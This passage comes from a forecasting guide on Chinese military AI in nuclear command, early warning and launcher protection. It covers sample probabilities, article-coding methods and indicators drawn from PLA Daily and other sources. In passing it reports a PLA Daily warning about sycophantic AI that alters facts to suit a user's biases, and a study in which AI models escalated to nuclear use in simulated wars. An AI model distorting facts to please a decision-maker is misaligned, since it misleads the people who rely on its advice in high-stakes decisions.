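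Reports of success need similar care. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticised people for making false reports to the Commission's leaders. If officers mislead their commanders, they may also mislead a military newspaper about how well their software works. An officer who complains in print that the software failed has less to gain, so the complaint should usually get a higher likelihood ratio than a claim of success.

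The analyst's expectations can distort a forecast even when the texts contain no deception. The analyst's notes show signs of this if every ambiguous term is interpreted to suit the forecast and no likelihood ratio is below 1. An analyst who is confident that next year's articles will raise the probability should raise it now.

One remedy is to ask a second reader to estimate the ratios without knowing the forecast. Another is to imagine that the same paper came from an American university. Few people would take a professor's neural network for recognising warheads as proof that the Pentagon was automating its nuclear forces. If the Chinese paper seems to be stronger evidence, the analyst should be able to give a reason, such as that its author works at the Air Force Early Warning Academy.

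### Six sample forecasts

The forecasts below are illustrations. Their probabilities are rough judgements, and another careful reader could reasonably choose quite different ones. The Pentagon's report would settle every question except the one about protecting launchers, which *PLA Daily* or China Central Television would settle.

| Use of AI | What China would be doing | Probability that it is doing so by the end of 2029 | Probability that the source says so by the end of 2030 |
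|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting early warning data | Using machine learning on data from missile warning satellites or radars | 70% | 20% |
| Decision support | Using AI to propose or compare options for nuclear retaliation | 35% | 6% |
| Guidance and penetrating defences | Fielding a nuclear-armed missile with AI that recognises targets or avoids interceptors | 40% | 8% |
| Protecting launchers | Using AI to plan how intercontinental missile launchers move or hide | 60% | 20% |
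| Cyber defence | Using AI to detect intruders on networks that carry nuclear orders | 75% | 3% |
| Delegated launch authority | Operating a system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision | 2% | Under 1% |

**Sorting early warning data.** China already has the sensors and the research, and launching on warning would need fast software. The forecast is no higher because conventional software may work well enough and is easier to trust when there is no data from real attacks. A contract that named both missile warning and machine learning would raise the first probability to about 90 per cent. A paper from a warning unit that had tested and rejected a neural network might lower it to 50 per cent.

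The PLA buys **decision-support software** for other purposes and already uses wargames to compare courses of action. The false reports that He Weidong complained about also give leaders a reason to want information that does not pass through their officers. The 2024 US–Chinese statement would not prevent the use of such software in nuclear decisions, but the few people who make those decisions may not want a program's advice. The forecast should rise to perhaps 50 per cent if a doctrinal textbook explained how such software was compatible with human control. It should fall if the PLA publicly blamed similar software for failures in conventional exercises.

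**Guidance and penetrating defences.** Engineers can test this software in flight, which makes it easier to adopt. But a warhead aimed at a city doesn't need to recognise its target, so for most nuclear missiles the main benefit would be avoiding interceptors. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks China is probably pursuing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons and that the DF-26 would suit them well. A smaller explosion has to be closer to its target to destroy it, so evidence that China had deployed such a warhead would raise the forecast. AI on the DF-26 should count only if the Department links it to the missile's nuclear version.

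**Protecting launchers.** Chinese fears about American AI are most relevant here, because planning routes around satellite passes is an obvious response to better tracking. The PLA also benefits if opponents think its launchers are hard to find, so official media may report the software even if it barely works. A yes is therefore more likely, but it would be weaker evidence that the software works well. Reports of missile brigades using such software in several separate exercises would raise the first probability. That probability would fall if China relied more on silos and early launch and less on hiding.

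**Cyber defence.** Software that detects intruders is widely available and politically uncontroversial, so China probably uses some on its nuclear networks or soon will. A public answer is very unlikely because nobody involved has much reason to publish one. A question about PLA networks in general would have a realistic chance of a yes, but the answer would be weaker evidence about nuclear command. An order banning machine learning from the most sensitive military networks would sharply lower the forecast.

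**Delegated launch authority.** The low figure depends mainly on the leadership's reluctance to give up control of warheads, even to its own officers. The Brookings essay says there is no major obstacle to a US–Chinese consensus on human control, but such statements would probably appear whether or not China planned to delegate launch authority. If Beijing withdrew from the 2024 statement, or a doctrinal text argued for automatic retaliation if the leadership were killed, the forecast might rise to 5 or 10 per cent. Credible evidence that China had tested an automatic launch system should raise it far more than any number of articles would.

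## Tracking the debate from year to year

The sample forecasts run to 2030, and China's military press will publish thousands more articles on AI before then. A forecaster who collects or classifies these articles differently each year cannot tell whether a change in the results comes from the Chinese debate or from the method.

### A yearly routine

The forecaster should search the same journals every year. The 16 that Wang and colleagues searched are a reasonable start for engineering, but a nuclear forecaster should add strategy journals, *National Defense Technology*, and the military theory pages of *PLA Daily*. If the forecaster finds a useful new journal in 2028, its articles should be counted separately until someone has searched its earlier issues. Otherwise, the addition will look like growing interest. Recording how many articles each journal publishes in a year also helps, because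 the forecaster can then calculate what share of them discuss AI in nuclear weapons.

Analysts next need a coding guide, a written set of rules for classifying passages. CSET built a framework of this kind for its study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, so that study can serve as an older baseline. A guide for nuclear AI should cover which of the six uses a passage discusses, whose forces it describes, and whether it is a description, a threat, a proposal or a report of work.

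Each rule needs examples of what does not count. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), a *PLA Daily* article of 1 October 2026, would appear in a search for AI and nuclear weapons because its opening lines mention both. But nuclear weapons appear there, with muskets and tanks, as inventions that did not change war through technology alone. The term 战略预警 can also produce false matches, because it can mean detecting missiles or judging whether an enemy intends to attack. Morris, Gao and Cheng reprint the abstract of a December 2025 article with this term in its title, by three authors at the National University of Defense Technology. The abstract is about judging an enemy's intentions and does not mention AI.

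Two people should then code the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement between them can mislead when a category is rare. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 200 passages as proposals for China's nuclear forces, but only 4 of the passages are the same. They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94 per cent, mostly because both left the same 184 unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

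kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these coders need a clearer rule.

A language model can replace the second coder, or do most of the coding, if someone checks it against a sample coded by hand. Even a small error rate matters, because if 150 of 2,500 articles are real cases, a model that wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others adds 47 false ones. Analysts who switch to a newer model should also run it on the earlier years, because otherwise an apparent trend may only be the result of changing models.

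Official wording needs its own dated log. Each entry should give the speaker, the audience, the Chinese text, the official English and, for comparison, the previous document of the same type. Morris and colleagues, for example, compared the 2005 and 2025 arms control white papers and found the later one more explicit about nuclear modernisation.

The forecaster should review past forecasts once a year without rewriting them. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the answer to all six sample questions about published reports is no, the forecasts score about 0.015, while someone who gave every question a probability of zero would score 0. If the Pentagon reports AI in early warning and the answer to the other five is no, the forecasts score 0.115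 and the person who gave only zeros scores 0.167.

The six questions will probably all resolve the same way, so they are a poor test of a forecaster's skill, and their answers are years away. The forecaster should therefore add questions that will be settled within a year or so, such as whether a new edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* will appear by the end of 2027.

### Counting articles in *PLA Daily*

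Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, conducted the largest count of this kind. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim searched the full texts by keyword and identified roughly 57,000 articles about AI, command or party control.

Lim then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to find articles that explicitly leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". Lim assigned the categories by matching text, not by hand or with a trained classifier, so the results measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, and an individual article may be in the wrong group.

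| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| The second group as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The 3.4-fold rise overstates the change because the newspaper was publishing far more about AI overall. As a share of AI articles, assertions of human authority rose by less than a third. If chance affects what editors print in a given year, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even with no underlying change.

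Articles linking AI to command are a better comparison, since only they have much reason to mention a commander's authority. Lim reports that their number roughly tripled. Measured against them, the share mentioning that authority grew by perhaps an eighth, but because the tripling is approximate, it may have barely grown. The newspaper has kept repeating its position as coverage grew, but the counts are weak evidence that it has become more insistent.

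*PLA Daily* publishes nothing without institutional approval, so Lim treats the repetition as evidence "not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment". The repetition shows what the PLA has endorsed in public, but it doesn't show what PLA officers believe.

The counts also cover command in general, and Lim does not report how many of the articles mention nuclear weapons. A battlefield commander is in a different position from Xi, who would decide on a nuclear launch, so a claim that AI cannot replace a brigade commander should hardly change a forecast of whether China will delegate launch authority to AI. Lim offers the article-level counts on request, so a forecaster could repeat the analysis on articles that also contain 核武器 ("nuclear weapons") or 核威慑 ("nuclear deterrence").

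Lim also looked for articles in the newspaper warning that officers frightened by purges may send false reports, which would corrupt the data that military AI learns from, but found none. About 340 articles do link AI to the quality or management of data. The yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. The term for fabricated data appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the next six months. The newspaper's writers may not have seen that purges could lead to false data, or they may know that they cannot blame Xi's campaign for it in print.

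Lim points out that software that relies on reports from units is more exposed to this problem than software that relies on sensor data. False readiness reports would therefore do more harm to a program that estimates how many launchers can fire than to one that sorts infrared signals.

### Reading them closely

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, surveyed all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. He found that 132 discussed military AI. Among those, 40 dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and feel, and 10 with battlefield awareness.

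Reading the publications revealed arguments that a count would miss. Some authors expect AI to take over military decisions in three phases. Commanders would first ask a language model about similar wars in history. Later, the model would draft whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and in the last phase AI would dominate battlefield decisions. One argument for expecting the last phase is that AI has already outscored most people on bar exams, so it could probably outperform most commanders too. Other authors expect humans to remain in charge for the foreseeable future.

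This seems to conflict with Lim's finding that the newspaper almost never supports replacing commanders. Both can be true if an author expects software to do nearly all the thinking while a human still signs the order. Lim's categories may also have missed a few dissenting articles. Takagi does not say how many authors expect the third phase, so there could be very few.

Takagi also found warnings that AI could cause unintended first strikes and let a crisis escalate faster than political leaders can react. This again suggests that escalation is missing from Wang and colleagues' sample partly because of the journals they chose, though the two studies also cover different years.

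Counting phrases can cover eight years of articles with little effort and shows when a phrase becomes more common. Close reading shows how writers use the phrase in their arguments, but reading a single year of articles cannot reveal a trend. A forecaster could combine the two methods by running a search like Lim's on all the articles and reading a random 100 of the matches each year. Reading another 50 articles that the search missed would show which new words to add to it.

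### What can distort a trend

New slogans raise keyword counts even if nothing else changes. In March 2023 Xi called for more combat forces "in new domains and of new qualities", a phrase Stokes (2024) places alongside the older goals of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 Xi told the Politburo that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system". Authors will probably repeat the new phrase, so a jump in keyword counts in the second half of 2026 would be weak evidence of new research.

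An old keyword list can miss new subjects. Liu reports, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, that *PLA Daily* warned in June 2026 about AI that alters facts to suit its user's biases. This is an important objection to AI decision support in a nuclear crisis, when a leader may already expect an attack. A search for the usual terms, such as "black box" or "data poisoning", could miss it.

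Foreign wars also lead Chinese publications to write more about military AI. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that a *PLA Daily* commentary described the use of AI in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as a turning point. Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reported an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime AI that spring. Recording whose forces each passage describes keeps analysts from mistaking such an increase for evidence of Chinese plans. Lingua Sinica's *Spare Words Win Wars* describes a PLA drive against jargon and long documents, which could make a term appear less often even if interest in the subject has not fallen.

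Access to military publications has changed along with access to CNKI. Morris (2026) writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that *China Military Science*, one of the Academy of Military Science's two leading journals, seems to have stopped being available to the public. The PLA had already removed access to its air force and navy newspapers. Some outsiders still obtain the journal, however. In August 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried a report, apparently from Bloomberg, on the journal's latest issue. In that issue, the major general who heads the Army Engineering University recommended using AI to automate decisions in real time. The recommendation seems bolder than the usual line in *PLA Daily*, though the wording had been translated twice.

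Purges remove authors and make the remaining ones more careful. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. A month later, the national legislature expelled nine PLA deputies, according to IDSA's *China Military Digest February 2026* (2026). The investigations have also reached the defence industry and research bodies, whose engineers write many of the papers a forecaster would want.

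Suppose 20 authors write 40 articles on nuclear AI in one year, and a purge then removes five of them who wrote 15. If everyone else writes as much as before, the total falls by 38 per cent although no remaining author has lost interest. Counting only articles by authors who were active throughout the period corrects for this, but not for editors who avoid a subject because a disgraced general favoured it.

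Purges may also change the decisions being forecast. Lim reports that Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders may want decision-support software to make up for officers they do not trust. By August, according to Lim, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, remained on the seven-seat Commission. A shortage of experienced advisers could make software more attractive to Xi, or make him less willing to trust anything the PLA gives him.

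Subjects can also move into classified channels. Victor notes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) that open sources rarely reveal secret war plans or weapons systems. Rules in force since March 2025 restrict what people may publish online about the PLA, including undisclosed defence technology. The PLA has also revised how it collects and evaluates work on military theory. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* reports that the changes include better screening of independent research. These changes could affect which work reaches the public.

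Analysts could check for secrecy by comparing sensitive papers with ordinary ones by the same authors. If a radar group stops publishing on missile warning but continues to publish on air traffic, secrecy becomes a more likely explanation, although the group may have lost its grant for the warning work.

Secrecy also weakens one of the best possible indicators, a doctrinal textbook that explains how AI in nuclear decisions is compatible with human control. PLA participants at an unofficial dialogue suggested to Morris that neither publisher of *Science of Military Strategy* plans a new edition. If they are right, analysts can't infer anything about policy from the absence of such an explanation.

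### Indicators to watch

An indicator is an observable fact, named in advance, that would raise or lower the probability of a forecast. The forecaster should also decide beforehand how large a change counts. For the first row of this table, a reasonable threshold would be a change of two percentage points that lasts two years.

| Indicator | Source | How often to check | Forecast it would move |
|---|---|---|---|
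| Share of AI-and-command articles that leave the final decision to a commander | *PLA Daily* | Every six months | Decision support: slightly up if the share falls |
| A PLA text argues that AI advice on nuclear use is compatible with human control | Doctrinal books, *China Military Science*, *PLA Daily* theory pages | Monthly | Decision support: up |
| The PLA blames AI for failures in exercises | *PLA Daily* | Every six months | Decision support: down |
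| Vacancies on the Central Military Commission | Defence ministry announcements | Every three months | Decision support: more uncertain, in either direction |
| A warning unit tests machine learning on real sensor data | Engineering journals | Every six months | Early warning: up if it works, down if the unit rejects it |
| A contract names both missile warning and machine learning | PLA procurement notices | Monthly, saving copies | Early warning: sharply up |
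| Several missile brigades use AI to plan routes in exercises | *PLA Daily*, China Central Television | Monthly | Protecting launchers: up |
| China fields a low-yield warhead on the DF-26 | Pentagon report | Yearly | Guidance: up |
| An order bans machine learning from sensitive military networks | Official regulations, *PLA Daily* | Every six months | Cyber defence: sharply down |
| Beijing withdraws from the 2024 statement on human control | Foreign ministry, joint statements | After each summit | Delegated launch authority: up |
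| Known authors keep their posts but stop writing about nuclear AI | List of authors and employers | Yearly | All six: silence becomes weaker evidence against adoption |

One event can move several indicators. If Xi praises AI in a speech, similar praise may appear in the newspaper, the journals and the grant applications within months, and the forecaster should count all of it as one piece of evidence.

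### Newsletters and translations

*PLA Watch*, from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, is the most useful regular service for this subject because it summarises Chinese articles, reprints abstracts and lists the authors' employers. It began as a monthly in January 2025, and a year later its news section began appearing every two weeks, according to *PLA Watch #13* (2026). The 18th issue appeared on 1 April 2026. Any newer issues should be on the Substack page the center now uses for all its newsletters.

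*PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025) provides a baseline for the PLA's debate on deterrence. It describes doubts in a *PLA Daily* article about whether artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, could be the "ultimate deterrent". The article cites an American study of simulated wars in which AI models escalated to nuclear use. Other PLA-affiliated researchers, drawing on Western scholars, thought AI could make deterrence more stable by improving perception and signaling, although they also saw risks.

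Other services were also still publishing in 2026. A February issue of the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* urged analysts to use the *PLA Daily* archive when studying the Zhang Youxia case. IDSA, an Indian defence institute, produces a monthly digest. Erickson posted a new translation from the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute in March and a research note from the same institute in August. These posts mostly concern the navy, so they are more helpful on submarines than on early warning.

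The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, the most important translator of PLA doctrine, may soon close. It translated the 2013 and 2020 editions of the *Science of Military Strategy* and, in March 2026, the 2004 missile force textbook. In September its director said that staff changes would effectively end it, while the Air Force said its mission would continue (Scanlon 2026, *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute*).

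Mattis and Nye (2026), in *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?*, report that ten civilians had done the work. The remaining military posts are for two sergeants and a deputy, and the deputy's post has been vacant for over a year. Mattis and Nye, both of the Jamestown Foundation, write that outside organisations like theirs cannot translate doctrine on the same scale. *Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes* (2026) reports that the leaders of the House Select Committee on China asked the Air Force for a briefing on 4 November. Forecasters should save the institute's translations now.

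Translations can arrive too late for a yearly review. According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the first English version of a January 2025 article appeared a year later, and it was incomplete and contained errors. Reading the Chinese is faster. People's Daily Online reposts many *PLA Daily* articles, including *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), on how AI improves military operations, which it carried on 3 November. Forecasters can use these reposts if the newspaper's own site becomes unavailable, but they must remove duplicates before counting articles.
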